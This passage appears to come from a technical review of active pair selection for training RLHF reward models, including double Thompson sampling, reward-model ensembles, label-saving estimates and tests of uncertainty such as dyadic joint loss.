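Li and colleagues proved a bound for a related algorithm that also draws two reward functions and takes the top response under each. It doesn't redraw, and it changes the posterior by giving a reward function extra weight if, on past prompts, that function scores the best available response far above the opposing response. As a result, optimistic reward functions are drawn more often. The idea comes from *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which gives an example where ordinary Thompson sampling does badly because it picks optimistic models too rarely.

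For rewards that are a weighted sum of d known features, Li and colleagues bound the total regret over T rounds by d√T, up to logarithmic factors. With a hundred times as many rounds, this bound grows about tenfold, so the bound on the average regret per round falls to about a tenth. No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. But the bound is too loose to be useful at the scale of current experiments. With an embedding of 2,500 numbers and 40,000 comparisons, d√T is 500,000, or more than 12 units of reward per comparison. Dwaracherla and colleagues' algorithm also lacks the optimistic term, so the theorem would not cover it even with linear heads.

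Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, prove a regret bound that grows like √T for a much wider class of models. Their algorithm makes one draw per round and compares the resulting behaviour with that of the previous round. The guarantee requires sampling from the exact posterior, which they describe as the computational bottleneck. Evidence for the language-model version of double Thompson sampling therefore has to come from experiments.

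### Five heads and four responses

To see which pairs the rule selects, suppose the language model has written responses A, B, C and D, and five heads give them these rewards.

| Head | A | B | C | D | Ranked highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | −1.0 | A |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 2.4 | −2.0 | C |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 1.0 | A |
| 4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 0.5 | −1.5 | B |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | A |

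Three heads rank A highest, one ranks B highest and one ranks C highest. The probability of being ranked highest is therefore 0.6 for A, 0.2 each for B and C, and 0 for D.

The first draw picks A with probability 0.6. The algorithm then redraws until it hits head 2 or head 4, so the opponent is equally likely to be B or C. A followed by B and A followed by C therefore each have probability 0.30.

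If the first draw picks B, which has probability 0.2, the redraws continue until they select one of the other four heads. Three of those rank A highest and one ranks C highest. B followed by A therefore has probability 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, and B followed by C has probability 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Likewise, C followed by A has probability 0.15, and C followed by B has probability 0.05.

The order of the two responses doesn't matter, so the rater sees

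A and B with probability 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45

A and C with probability 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45

B and C with probability 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10

This leaves out the random fallback, which would almost never be needed here with 30 tries allowed. For any two responses with probabilities p and q of being ranked best, the same reasoning gives a probability of pq/(1 − p) + pq/(1 − q) that they are drawn as a pair.

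A is in 90% of the pairs, even though its reward varies least across the heads, with a standard deviation of only 0.10. This makes sense if the aim is to find the best response, because the heads already give A a consistently high reward and the remaining question is whether B or C is better than A.

B and C appear equally often, although B's average reward is 1.68 and C's is only 0.82. Four of the five heads consider C much worse than A, but head 2 ranks it first by a clear margin, and a comparison between A and C tests whether head 2 is right. Suppose the rater picks C. Head 2 had given that outcome a probability of 0.62, and the other heads had given it between 0.13 and 0.21. If the heads started with equal weights, Bayes' rule raises the weight on head 2 from 0.20 to 0.47, and C becomes the response most likely to be best. (Real training adjusts the heads rather than reweighting them,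 but it also moves them toward the rater's choice.)

### The response that raters never see

D has the most uncertain reward, with values from −2.0 to 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1.3, compared with 0.8 for C. The maximum-variance rule would send C and D to the rater. Double Thompson sampling never selects D, because none of the five heads ranks it first. Even under head 5, which gives D its highest reward, A scores 0.8 higher.

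The rule is meant to work this way. Learning that D's reward is 1.2 instead of −2.0 would make the reward model more accurate, but a developer using best-of-N selection would still give the user some other response. Uncertainty about a response affects the rule's choices only if the response might be the best one.

Ignoring D has drawbacks. Its estimated chance of being best is zero under the five heads, which is surely too low. If D's true reward followed a normal distribution with a mean of −0.46, its average across the heads, and a standard deviation of 1.3, it would have about a 3% chance of exceeding 2, roughly A's reward. An ensemble of five can't represent a chance that small. A label on D might also improve the reward estimates for similar responses to other prompts, where they could be serious contenders. Double Thompson sampling doesn't account for this benefit because it compares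 only the current prompt's candidates.

Wu and Liu's double Thompson sampling also collects poor data for ranking the weaker options. In *Statistical Consequences of Dueling Bandits*, Saxena, Chen and Liu (2021) compared random pairing with a version of the algorithm that never pairs an option with itself, using simulated studies with three or five options. The algorithm showed the best option to almost every participant. But random pairing needed fewer participants to reach an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two options. When the options were equally good, the algorithm's data also produced more false findings of a difference. A developer who needs accurate scores for bad responses, perhaps to filter them out, should also have raters compare some bad responses.

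### When the heads agree

As labels accumulate, more heads rank the same response first, so redraws become more frequent. If a share p of the heads ranks the first pick highest, drawing a different second response takes 1/(1 − p) tries on average, which is 2.5 when p is 0.6 and 10 when p is 0.9.

A limit of 30 tries works well enough with ten heads. If nine of them rank the same response first, there is a 4% chance that 30 tries all miss the tenth. If 99 out of a hundred heads agree, that chance is 74%, so the algorithm would usually choose the opponent at random even though one head ranks a different response first. A developer can avoid this by setting aside every head that ranks the first pick highest and drawing once from the rest. This gives the same pair probabilities as redrawing, except in the cases that would have hit the limit.

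If all the heads favour the same candidate, redrawing can't produce a different second response, so the fallback pairs the favourite with a random candidate. The favourite usually wins this comparison by a wide margin, so the label adds little information. A developer could skip the prompt and instead label one where the heads disagree. Asghari and colleagues mention choosing informative prompts as future work.

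However, skipping every such prompt would be unwise. The heads may agree because the labels provide enough evidence, or because training has made them too similar. In the second case, they may all be wrong, and a random opponent is one of the few remaining ways to find out. The fallback rate is worth recording because a sharp rise after only a few labels suggests that the heads have collapsed.

### Near-identical candidates

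The rule depends only on which response each head ranks first, not by how much. This causes trouble when the candidate set contains two versions of the same answer, such as "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which Asghari and colleagues found among 16 responses to one prompt.

Suppose the language model in the five-head example also writes A′, a copy of A with one word changed. Each head gives A and A′ almost the same reward. Say heads 1 and 3 still rank A highest, but head 5 now ranks A′ highest by 0.01. The probabilities of being best become 0.4 for A and 0.2 each for A′, B and C. The heads do disagree about whether A or A′ is better, but only by about 0.01 of reward, and raters can hardly tell the two apart. The formula still gives this pair a probability of 0.23, so nearly a quarter of the comparisons would go to it.

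Step 4 doesn't prevent this, because it only requires the two responses to be different. The algorithm printed by Dwaracherla and colleagues checks for a difference by comparing the responses' positions in the list, so two copies of the same text could pass. Exact duplicates are easy to remove before scoring. To catch paraphrases, a developer could treat the opponent as a repeat whenever its reward is within a small margin of the first response's reward under both drawn heads. A margin that is too wide would also discard useful comparisons between different answers of similar quality.

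Another approach is to generate more varied candidates. Asghari and colleagues have the language model choose each token, a word or piece of a word, from the five most probable ones, in proportion to their probabilities. Melikidze and colleagues collect responses from 30 models with between 0.5 billion and 671 billion parameters. They also instruct each model to focus on helpfulness, truthfulness or honesty, chosen at random. Short answers remain difficult to vary because there are few ways to say, for example, that a remark is positive.

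### When the best response is missing

Each probability in the five-head example is the probability that a response is the best of the four the language model wrote. No choice of pair can reveal a better response that the language model didn't write.

How often this happens depends on the language model and the size of the candidate set. If a model writes an excellent response to a prompt 1% of the time, a set of 16 candidates includes at least one with probability 15%, and a set of 100 does with probability 63%. If it does so 0.1% of the time, the probabilities are 1.6% and 9.5%. Dwaracherla and colleagues motivate their work with the hope that human feedback could pick out one ingenious idea among the millions or billions a model generates. If one response in a million contained such an idea, a set of 100 would include one for about one prompt in 10,000.

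Larger sets help, but every extra candidate takes computation to write and score, and the gains shrink. Going from 100 candidates to 200 raises the 63% chance of including an excellent response to 87%, and another 100 raises it to 95%. The reward model can still learn from labels on ordinary responses to recognize an excellent one, but it can't make excellent responses more common while the language model stays fixed. Liu and colleagues tested this arrangement, with active selection of pairs and best-of-N responses from a fixed language model, and performance stopped improving once the reward model had converged.

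## Label savings when only the reward model learns

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) used ensembles to choose which data to label and found no benefit over choosing at random. In 2024, Dwaracherla and colleagues reported that double Thompson sampling matched passive collection with about a tenth of the labels. They believed this was the first demonstration of a substantial benefit for large language models. Their experiment trained only the reward model and kept the language model, Gemini Nano, fixed. Later work, including a study by Asghari and colleagues in the same group, also updates the language model and reports larger savings.

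### Four rules

The prompts came from a dataset of conversations in which crowdworkers asked an Anthropic model for help, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Each round added 32 comparisons to the training buffer, so 40,000 comparisons take 1,250 rounds. The buffer held the latest 3,200 comparisons. Dwaracherla and colleagues tested every rule, including passive collection, by best-of-100 selection on the 2,048 test prompts and averaged the results over five runs with different random seeds.

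Besides passive collection, double Thompson sampling and the maximum-variance rule, the experiment included Boltzmann exploration, which needs only one score per response. It picks the first response with probability

P(response i) = exp(rᵢ/τ) / sum over candidates of exp(rⱼ/τ)

and then picks the second from the remaining candidates in the same way. The number τ is called the temperature. A very high temperature makes all candidates about equally likely, which amounts to passive collection, and a temperature near zero selects the two with the highest scores. Dwaracherla and colleagues tried eight temperatures and found that small ones worked best. They also tried always taking the top response and drawing only the second at random, which did no better. Of all the rules they tested that use a single score, Boltzmann exploration performed best.

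A single score can't distinguish a response that might be excellent from one that is merely second-rate. In the five-head example from the previous section, the rewards of A, B, C and D averaged over the heads are 1.96, 1.68, 0.82 and −0.46. With these averages as its scores and a temperature of 0.1, Boltzmann exploration sends C to the rater less than once in 5,000 comparisons. Double Thompson sampling includes C in 55% of its pairs, because one head ranks it first. Raising the temperature to 1 brings C into 36% of the Boltzmann pairs, but it also brings D into 11%, although no head ranks D first.

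For the maximum-variance rule, the learner drew 30 heads, with repeats, from its ensemble of ten. It then sent the rater the pair, out of 4,950 possible pairs, whose predicted preference varied most across those draws.

### A tenfold saving

All three active rules learned faster than passive collection and reached higher win rates. Double Thompson sampling did best, needing roughly 3,000 comparisons to reach the win rate that passive collection reached with 30,000. Those 3,000 comparisons took about 94 rounds, so its buffer had not yet filled.

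The maximum-variance rule did very well in the early rounds but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept collecting information that didn't help find good responses. This seems plausible. Early on, the heads disagree about almost everything, so resolving their largest disagreements is likely to improve the reward model overall. Once they have learned the broad patterns of preference, the largest remaining disagreements may well be about strange responses that nobody would choose, and the rule has plenty of chances to find one among 100 candidates.

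The rules that use uncertainty had ten networks, while Boltzmann exploration had one, and averaging several networks often improves predictions. That probably doesn't explain the gap, because the ensemble and the single network predicted individual comparisons about equally well when trained on 40,000 of them. The ensemble was better at joint predictions, which the next section covers.

Dwaracherla and colleagues also tracked the predictions for one test prompt with two responses. The simulated rater prefers the first response 57.5% of the time, a reward difference of only 0.30. At some points in training, both learners predicted that the rater would prefer the second. But the ensemble's range of two standard deviations still extended above 50%, and after 40,000 comparisons its prediction was above 50% too, while the Boltzmann learner's prediction was never corrected.

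The prompt was from the test set, so both learners had to score these responses using labels from other prompts. A Boltzmann learner that underrates some type of response seldom selects it, so it collects few labels that could correct the error. Double Thompson sampling keeps selecting that type as long as some heads rank it first. One prompt can illustrate this mechanism, but it cannot show how often such recoveries happen or how much of the saving they explain.

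### Reading a saving from two curves

A label saving is the ratio of the numbers of labels two methods need to reach the same win rate. On a graph with labels along the bottom and win rate up the side, it compares the two methods' curves horizontally. These invented win rates illustrate the calculation.

| Labels | Passive collection | Active selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 3,000 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
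| 10,000 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 30,000 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Active selection reaches a win rate of 0.64 with 1,000 labels, while passive collection needs 3,000, so the saving is threefold. At a win rate of 0.70, the saving is tenfold. If passive collection levels off at 0.71, it never reaches 0.72, and the saving there is infinite. These figures all describe the same two curves, so a label saving means little without its win rate.

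Two methods can have similar win rates at the same number of labels even when one needs far fewer labels to reach a given win rate. Switching to the better method in the table would raise the win rate by only 0.03 for a developer with a fixed budget of 30,000 labels, but a developer who only needs a win rate of 0.70 could cut the budget by 90%.

Large savings are also harder to measure accurately, because they tend to occur where the slower curve is nearly flat. In the table, passive collection's win rate rises by only 0.02 as its labels triple from 10,000 to 30,000. If that measured win rate were wrong by 0.005, the true saving could be anywhere from about 7.6 to 13 times, rather than tenfold. An error that large is quite possible with 2,048 test prompts, although using the same prompts for every method cancels part of it.

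Dwaracherla and colleagues conclude from their graph that the saving grows with the amount of feedback, though they also call the plots inconclusive. They plot the labels needed by double Thompson sampling against the labels needed by each alternative, and describe the curves as concave (flattening as they rise). That shape implies a growing saving if the alternative's labels are on the horizontal axis. But their text puts double Thompson sampling on that axis, and then a growing saving would require curves that get steeper.

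Two years later, Asghari and colleagues put the gains in earlier work at two to five times, in a passage that discusses the Gemini Nano experiment and others. They don't explain how this fits with the tenfold figure. Possibly they were referring to a lower win rate, where the saving would be smaller.

Liu and colleagues object that the win rate does not measure the quality of the responses that raters read during training, which double Thompson sampling was also designed to keep high. This omission matters little when the raters are paid.

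### Why all the curves flatten

In the experiment, every rule's win rate appeared to level off. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's capacity, roughly the number of parameters it can learn from feedback. Once a small network has learned what it can represent, further labels don't help much.

Making a single head wider brought no substantial improvement, so the heads may not be the main constraint. The frozen backbone is a more likely constraint, and Dwaracherla and colleagues expect that training it would improve performance.

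The candidate set also limits the win rate. Suppose the rewards of Gemini Nano's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 100 responses is then about 2.5 above the average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it beats a randomly drawn response about 89% of the time, so even a perfect reward model could not achieve a higher win rate. A reward model whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the true rewards would achieve about 72%.

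All four rules used the same language model and the same number of candidates at test time, so the candidate ceiling can't explain why their curves levelled off at different heights. The buffer might explain it, because a passive learner that has collected 30,000 comparisons trains on only the latest 3,200. The other 26,800 affect it only through what remains in the network's weights. A developer who had paid for 30,000 labels would probably train on all of them, which might raise the passive curve and shrink the saving. Double Thompson sampling also discards old comparisons, but those it keeps are mostly between strong candidates, where best-of-100 selection needs accuracy.

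Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that the saving could reach several orders of magnitude with billions of interactions, but the flattening makes the experiment weak support for that prediction. A ratio that large could come from faster learning, or from passive collection levelling off just below the target. They do say that continued improvement would require more capacity.

### Costs that the label count leaves out

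Dwaracherla and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each rule, trying five strengths for the penalty on the weights, three numbers of training steps per round and, for the ensembles, three output scales. Separate tuning is reasonable because extra training steps helped the maximum-variance rule but started to cause overfitting with the others. However, trying every combination for one ensemble takes 45 runs, or 1.8 million labels at 40,000 comparisons per run. The saving is calculated without counting these labels.

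Simulated labels make such a search practical. A developer using human raters would have to tune the settings in simulation first and hope that they carried over. Asghari and colleagues later used separate prompts for tuning and final evaluation, a precaution not mentioned in the 2024 paper.

The candidates cost computation as well. Passive collection needs only two responses per label, while the active rules in this experiment needed 100. At the tenfold saving, double Thompson sampling would have Gemini Nano write 300,000 responses during training, compared with 60,000 for passive collection. Let L be the cost of a label, c the cost of generating a response, and s the label saving. Double Thompson sampling is cheaper overall when

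L/c > (100 − 2s) / (s − 1)

If choosing pairs actively cuts the number of labels tenfold, it is cheaper than passive collection only when a label costs more than about nine responses. The threshold rises to 47 responses for a threefold cut and 96 for a twofold cut. Paying a person to read two long answers will often cost more than that, especially if the language model is small. If another model supplies the labels, a label may cost little more than a response, and passive collection could be cheaper.

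Smaller candidate sets lower the threshold. With 16 candidates, the number Asghari and colleagues used, a tenfold saving would require only 48,000 responses, fewer than passive collection needs. But the 2024 experiment used 100 candidates throughout, so it doesn't show how much of the saving would remain with 16.

When the rater is a customer waiting for an answer, the delay may matter more than the cost. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) avoids most of the delay by choosing between six tutoring styles before generating any answers. The system estimates how well each style suits the question, picks two styles, and generates only those two answers. The drawback is that it can't detect when a particular answer turns out unusually well.

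### How good a stand-in the simulated rater is

For their simulated rater, Dwaracherla and colleagues trained a reward model built on Gemini Pro, using Anthropic's human comparisons. It agreed with the human choice 75.5% of the time on the helpfulness evaluation set. If it labels the same pair twice, the two labels match with an average probability of about 0.62. For a pair with a match probability of 0.62, one response wins about 74.5% of the time, since 0.745² + 0.255² ≈ 0.62.

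That much noise is realistic, or perhaps slightly high. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports about 63% agreement between Anthropic researchers and the crowdworkers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. These figures come from different sets of responses, so the comparison is rough.

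The structure of the noise is less realistic. Dwaracherla and colleagues interpret it mainly as disagreement between raters, because they think one person is unlikely to judge the same pair inconsistently. But the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reversed about a third of their choices after three days. The simulated rater also draws each label independently, whereas a person who likes short answers will favour them consistently. If one such person labelled a whole round of 32 pairs, the errors would all push the reward model towards short answers. The experiment did not test any selection rule under these conditions.

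Double Thompson sampling may also rely on the simulated rater where it is least accurate. The Anthropic researchers found that their reward models predicted human choices less well when both responses scored highly, and double Thompson sampling tends to select such pairs. If the Gemini Pro rater has the same weakness, many of its labels would differ from real people's. This wouldn't show up in the win rate, because the same rater also judges the final responses.

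A second, independently trained judge would be a useful check on the results. Puech and colleagues ran their tutoring benchmark with two models simulating the student. On 204 comparisons that two of the researchers had also judged, the models agreed with each other 81.4% of the time and with the researchers about 73.5%. The researchers agreed with each other on 69.6%. Part of the models' closer agreement probably comes from using averaged or direct probability estimates, which are steadier than single human choices. The models may also share preferences that people don't have. If the same model is both rater and judge, the measured saving could depend on those preferences.

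### No test with live raters

No published experiment appears to have tested double Thompson sampling of language-model responses with people supplying the labels as the reward model learns. The tenfold figure therefore comes from learning the preferences of a Gemini Pro model.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings et al., 2025) is the closest human study. Its method learns one person's tastes by asking about the pairs whose predicted preference is most uncertain. Each of 28 volunteers made 15 comparisons for training and then 15 more for evaluation, and they preferred the personalized response to GPT-4o's ordinary one 67% of the time. But no volunteers trained the system on random pairs, so the study doesn't measure how much the selection helped. The comparison with random selection used simulated users, and for them 15 selected pairs were as effective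 as more than 40 random ones.

*CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) compared two adaptive selection systems live, with 41 people who didn't know which system was which. However, the systems were learning which language model suited each participant, and neither chose pairs at random.

A live test would also have to refit the reward model quickly. In Anthropic's early work with crowdworkers, researchers updated the language models about once a week and collected 22,000 comparisons in about five weeks, or about 4,400 between updates. In the Gemini Nano experiment, double Thompson sampling reached its tenfold saving after about 3,000 comparisons. If a developer collected comparisons at Anthropic's pace and refitted the heads only once a week, untrained heads would choose all 3,000 of those pairs. Small heads on a frozen backbone take little compute to refit, so a developer could update them many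 times a day if the raters' choices arrived promptly.

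## Checking whether the uncertainty can be trusted

Two years before the Gemini Nano experiment, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving used an ensemble to choose which human comparisons to learn from, and it did no better than choosing at random. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, they also found that the ensemble's disagreement was only weakly related to its errors. A developer who doesn't check this relationship could build an elaborate selection system that works no better than random selection.

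### The ensemble that did not help

The data were about 93,000 comparisons in which people had chosen between two automatically generated summaries of a Reddit post. At each step the learner received 16 random comparisons, selected one, and only then received the label showing which summary the person had preferred. It stopped after 4,096 labels. Each member of the ensemble was a language model of 417 million parameters with a new, randomly initialized final layer, and training adjusted the whole network. To make the members differ more, each one trained on a random half of the comparisons, with those comparisons counted double.

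Gleave and Irving tried three ways of choosing comparisons to label. They chose the comparison whose predicted probability was nearest to 0.5, used the maximum-variance rule, or used a version of Thompson sampling that drew one ensemble member at random and took the comparison with the highest reward under that member. Over five runs, none of these methods predicted held-out human choices significantly better than random selection. The result was the same after 1,024 labels and on summaries of news articles.

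There was little room for a gain, because a model of the same size trained on the full dataset agreed with people on only 61.8% of the test comparisons, and guessing gives 50%. Even a rule that saved many labels might have raised accuracy by only a point or two, which is hard to detect with five runs.

To see whether the uncertainty estimates were at fault, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labelers with a model trained on all the human labels. They then knew the exact probability behind every label and could calculate the ensemble's error on each comparison. The rank correlation between this error and the variance across ensemble members was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42. Larger language models did modestly better, and randomly halving the data made no significant difference.

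Gleave and Irving conclude that the uncertainty explains at most 13% of the variance in model error (0.36 squared is 0.13). That makes the ensemble seem worse than it was. With a correlation of 0.36, if you pick two comparisons at random, the one with the higher variance has the larger error roughly 62% of the time. Even a perfect posterior wouldn't reach 100%, because it gives the typical size of an error, and the actual error on one comparison may be small by luck. If errors are normally distributed and typically twice as large on one comparison as on another, the more uncertain comparison has the larger error only 70% of the time.

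Gleave and Irving's experiment differs in several ways from the successful 2024 experiment by Dwaracherla and colleagues. Gleave and Irving's learner chose among 16 ready-made comparisons, whereas each rule in the 2024 experiment chose among 4,950 pairs for every prompt. Gleave and Irving warn that using ready-made comparisons may understate the benefit, since newly made pairs could be more informative than any in the dataset. Their ensemble had no anchoring. Their labels came from people, while the 2024 labels came from a simulated rater that follows the Bradley–Terry formula. They scored the reward model on predicting choices between existing summaries, not on finding the best of 100 responses.

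The Thompson sampling rule itself was also flawed because it compared rewards across posts. Comparisons determine only the differences between a member's rewards within a post, so its rewards for each post can all shift by an arbitrary constant. These constants partly determined the rule's rankings.

The maximum-variance rule doesn't have this problem, and it targets the predictions that the test measured. Its failure is harder to explain, especially because the rule had helped in about three quarters of the robot-control and Atari tasks in earlier work that Gleave and Irving cite. No published experiment appears to have changed these differences one at a time, so nobody knows which mattered most.

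### Why ordinary loss misses the fault

Gleave and Irving's reward models were well calibrated when trained on the full dataset. When a model gave a summary a 70% chance of being chosen, people chose it about 70% of the time. This calibration concerns only the average prediction, which can be right even when the disagreement among the predictions being averaged is meaningless.

The usual test of a reward model is its loss on held-out labels, which is the negative natural log of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. For an ensemble, that probability is the average over heads. An ensemble whose two heads predict 0.9 and 0.1 therefore has the same loss as a single model that predicts 0.5. The loss is 0.69 whichever response the rater picks.

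The difference appears with a second label on the same comparison. If the two heads are right to disagree, the first label is strong evidence about the second. If raters are evenly split, it is no evidence at all. The joint loss measures this by scoring several labels together:

joint loss = −ln [ average over heads of P(label 1 | head) × P(label 2 | head) × … ]

Each head's probabilities are multiplied first, and the averaging comes afterwards. Averaging first would bring back the ordinary loss.

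Take two comparisons, one between packing lists and one between tax answers. In each of them raters prefer one response 90% of the time, but the reward model has no labels yet to show which one, and the answer for packing lists has no bearing on the answer for tax. Three reward models all give every response an average chance of 50%. One is a single estimate. Another has four heads, covering every combination of 0.9 and 0.1 for the two comparisons. The last has two heads, one predicting 0.9 for the first response in both comparisons and the other predicting 0.1 in both, so it wrongly treats the two questions as one. Their expected losses are:

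| Reward model | One label | Two labels on the same comparison | One label on each comparison | Average of the two-label cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single estimate | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Four heads | 0.69 | 1.16 | 1.39 | 1.28 |
| Two linked heads | 0.69 | 1.16 | 1.65 | 1.41 |

The heads give a probability of (0.9² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.41 to both labels favoring a given response, and 0.09 to one label favoring each response in a given order. The losses are the negative natural logs of these probabilities, 0.89 and 2.41. Real raters would produce matching labels 82% of the time, so the average loss is 0.82 × 0.89 + 0.18 × 2.41 = 1.16.

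Ordinary loss doesn't distinguish the three models. Testing on one repeated comparison reveals the weakness of the single estimate but not that of the linked heads. The four heads score best only when the test mixes repeated and different comparisons.

Dyadic sampling is based on that mixture. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. The tester picks two inputs at random, samples ten times from those two with replacement, and computes the joint loss on the ten labels. Averaging over many repetitions gives the dyadic joint loss. For a reward model, each input is a prompt with two responses.

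Drawing ten unrelated inputs wouldn't work. Osband and colleagues give the example of a bag of coins, each with its own unknown bias. If the bag holds a million coins, ten random draws repeat a coin less than once in 20,000 tries, so a model that knows tosses of the same coin are related has almost no chance to benefit from knowing it. In a simple prediction problem with five or more input features, even 10,000 random inputs did not give the best possible predictor a twofold advantage over one that always predicted 50%, while dyadic sampling distinguished the two with ten inputs.

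Osband and colleagues also tuned seven methods on ten real datasets, most of them small images. None predicted single labels significantly better than an ordinary network, but their dyadic losses differed widely. In synthetic tests, adding fixed random networks to an ensemble greatly improved its dyadic loss when training data were scarce. The more input features there were, the more data counted as scarce. The improvement supports the design that Asghari and colleagues later chose for Gemma, although none of the datasets involved language.

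### The check on the Gemini Nano ensemble

Dwaracherla and colleagues trained a single network and their ten-head ensemble on 40,000 comparisons each. The two had similar ordinary losses, but the ensemble had a far lower dyadic joint loss. Comparing only ordinary losses would have given no reason to prefer the ensemble, yet the best selection rule in the experiment used it. They also used the dyadic loss to choose learning rates.

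They call the result a sanity check, and it should be treated only as one. A single estimate treats repeated labels as unrelated, so an ensemble with almost any genuine disagreement among its heads will have a lower loss. Even heads whose spread is a third of the correct width, as in the earlier calculation with nine labels, would pass. The loss is more informative for comparing two ensembles, such as ones with different anchor strengths, because it penalizes both too little and too much disagreement.

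If the test pairs comparisons at random, the two usually come from different prompts, whereas double Thompson sampling chooses among responses to one prompt. A developer could make the test more relevant by drawing both from one candidate set, such as A against B and B against C.

Dwaracherla and colleagues had the simulated rater's exact probabilities, but a typical human dataset has only one label per comparison. Copying that label ten times would treat every choice as unanimous. On an evenly split pair, heads predicting 0.9 and 0.1 would then score better than a correct estimate of 0.5, so false disagreement would improve the test score. Having several people judge each of a few hundred held-out comparisons would address this.

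### What RewardUQ measured

*RewardUQ* used different tests. It takes the mean and standard deviation of each response's reward across heads and builds an interval around the mean, two standard deviations either way for an ensemble of heads. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. Let w be the share of comparisons the model predicts correctly, c the share it predicts correctly and confidently, and f the share it predicts wrongly and confidently. The ranking score is then

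score = c / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − f / ((1 − w) + 0.2w)

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 comparisons right, and is confident on 400 of those and on 40 of the 200 it gets wrong. Its uncertainty seems useful, since it is confident on half of its correct answers but only a fifth of its mistakes. Its score is 0.4/0.84 − 0.04/0.36, or 0.37. An equally accurate model that is always confident gets a higher score of 0.8/0.84 − 0.2/0.36, or 0.40.

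High accuracy can therefore make up for poor uncertainty estimates. *RewardUQ* partly guards against this by screening settings for calibration before ranking them. Its main calibration measure sorts predictions into bins and compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of wins. A second measure does the same for the upper and lower bounds but penalizes them only for being too narrow, so bounds of 0 and 1 on every comparison would get a perfect result.

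*RewardUQ* tuned the four methods on UltraFeedback, trained them on three datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons, and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of preference pairs. On the two backbones it examined closely, all four methods had calibration errors below 0.1 and errors in the bounds below 0.01. The scores varied more, and no method won consistently. Starting from a reward model improved both accuracy and the share of confident correct predictions. The score improved by diminishing amounts as backbones grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. The error in the bounds jumped for heads on the largest general-purpose backbone, which has 32 billion parameters.

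Oddly, the best-scoring ensemble of heads in the search for good settings had no anchoring for two of the ten backbones. Anchoring may have helped little there, but the score is also a poor measure of disagreement among the heads on subjects without labels, which anchoring preserves.

*RewardUQ* provides good evidence for starting from a reward model. It did not use any of its models to select comparisons, so its results are weak evidence about which method would save the most labels.

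Better uncertainty estimates don't always lead to better controllers. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) trained reward models for simulated robots and mazes on 60 comparisons per task. Their method finds 200 directions in which the network's weights tend to move during training. It keeps a normal distribution over positions along those directions and updates it after each label, so it can draw any number of reward functions. Across 12 tasks, it predicted preferences as well as or better than an ensemble of five networks and trained about five times faster. It also had the lowest calibration error on the one task where Zhou and Biyik measured calibration. But controllers trained on the learned rewards performed about equally well whichever method had produced the reward model.

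The selection rule mattered too. Zhou and Biyik compared five methods of estimating uncertainty, and the only rule that matched or beat random selection with all five was to choose the comparison whose label should reveal the most about the reward function. Choosing by disagreement alone did worse than random selection with at least one method. Zhou and Biyik did not test joint predictions, and they are unsure whether their approach would work for reward models the size of a large language model.

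### Ten heads or a hundred

Dwaracherla and colleagues saw little improvement beyond ten heads, even though ten heads will usually miss a response with a 3% chance of being the best. But the correlation Gleave and Irving measured kept rising up to 42 members.

The two findings may be consistent, because the experiments measured different things. Dwaracherla and colleagues measured the win rate after double Thompson sampling, which uses only each head's top choice. Gleave and Irving measured the variance itself, which a small ensemble estimates poorly. For normally distributed rewards, the standard deviation across heads is typically off by about 50% with 3 heads, 24% with 10, 11% with 42 and 7% with 100. The maximum-variance rule is particularly sensitive to this noise because it takes the largest of 4,950 estimates, so it tends to select pairs whose variance the ensemble has overestimated.

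In double Thompson sampling, an ensemble with too few heads can agree on the best response even when the true posterior is uncertain. Suppose the true posterior gives the favourite a 90% chance of being best. Ten independent heads will all rank it first 35% of the time, and the algorithm then has to choose the opponent at random, even though there is a one-in-ten chance that some other response is better. A hundred heads would almost never be unanimous. The algorithm also uses the same ten heads to choose every pair in a batch, so a plausible reward function missing from the ensemble is missing for every prompt in that batch.

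A developer can check whether extra heads are near-copies of the first ten by counting how many different responses the heads rank first. Suppose one response has a 70% chance of being best and ten others have 3% each. Ten independent heads would rank about 3.6 different responses first on average, and a hundred would rank about 10.5. If the count hardly rises with more heads, even on a subject with few labels, the heads are too similar, and training more of them in the same way won't help.

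### Drawing each reward separately

A sound ensemble can still produce bad pairs if the selection rule misuses it. Suppose two heads both score response A 0.5 higher than response B, but one head's rewards are all shifted up by 2 and the other's are all shifted down by 2.

| Head | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | −1.5 | −2.0 |

A joint draw picks one head and ranks both responses with it, so A always comes first. Melikidze and colleagues instead draw each response's reward separately, from a uniform distribution that extends a multiple of the standard deviation either side of the mean reward. With a multiple of one, A's reward falls between −1.5 and 2.5 and B's between −2 and 2. B then beats A in 38% of draws, although both heads score it lower.

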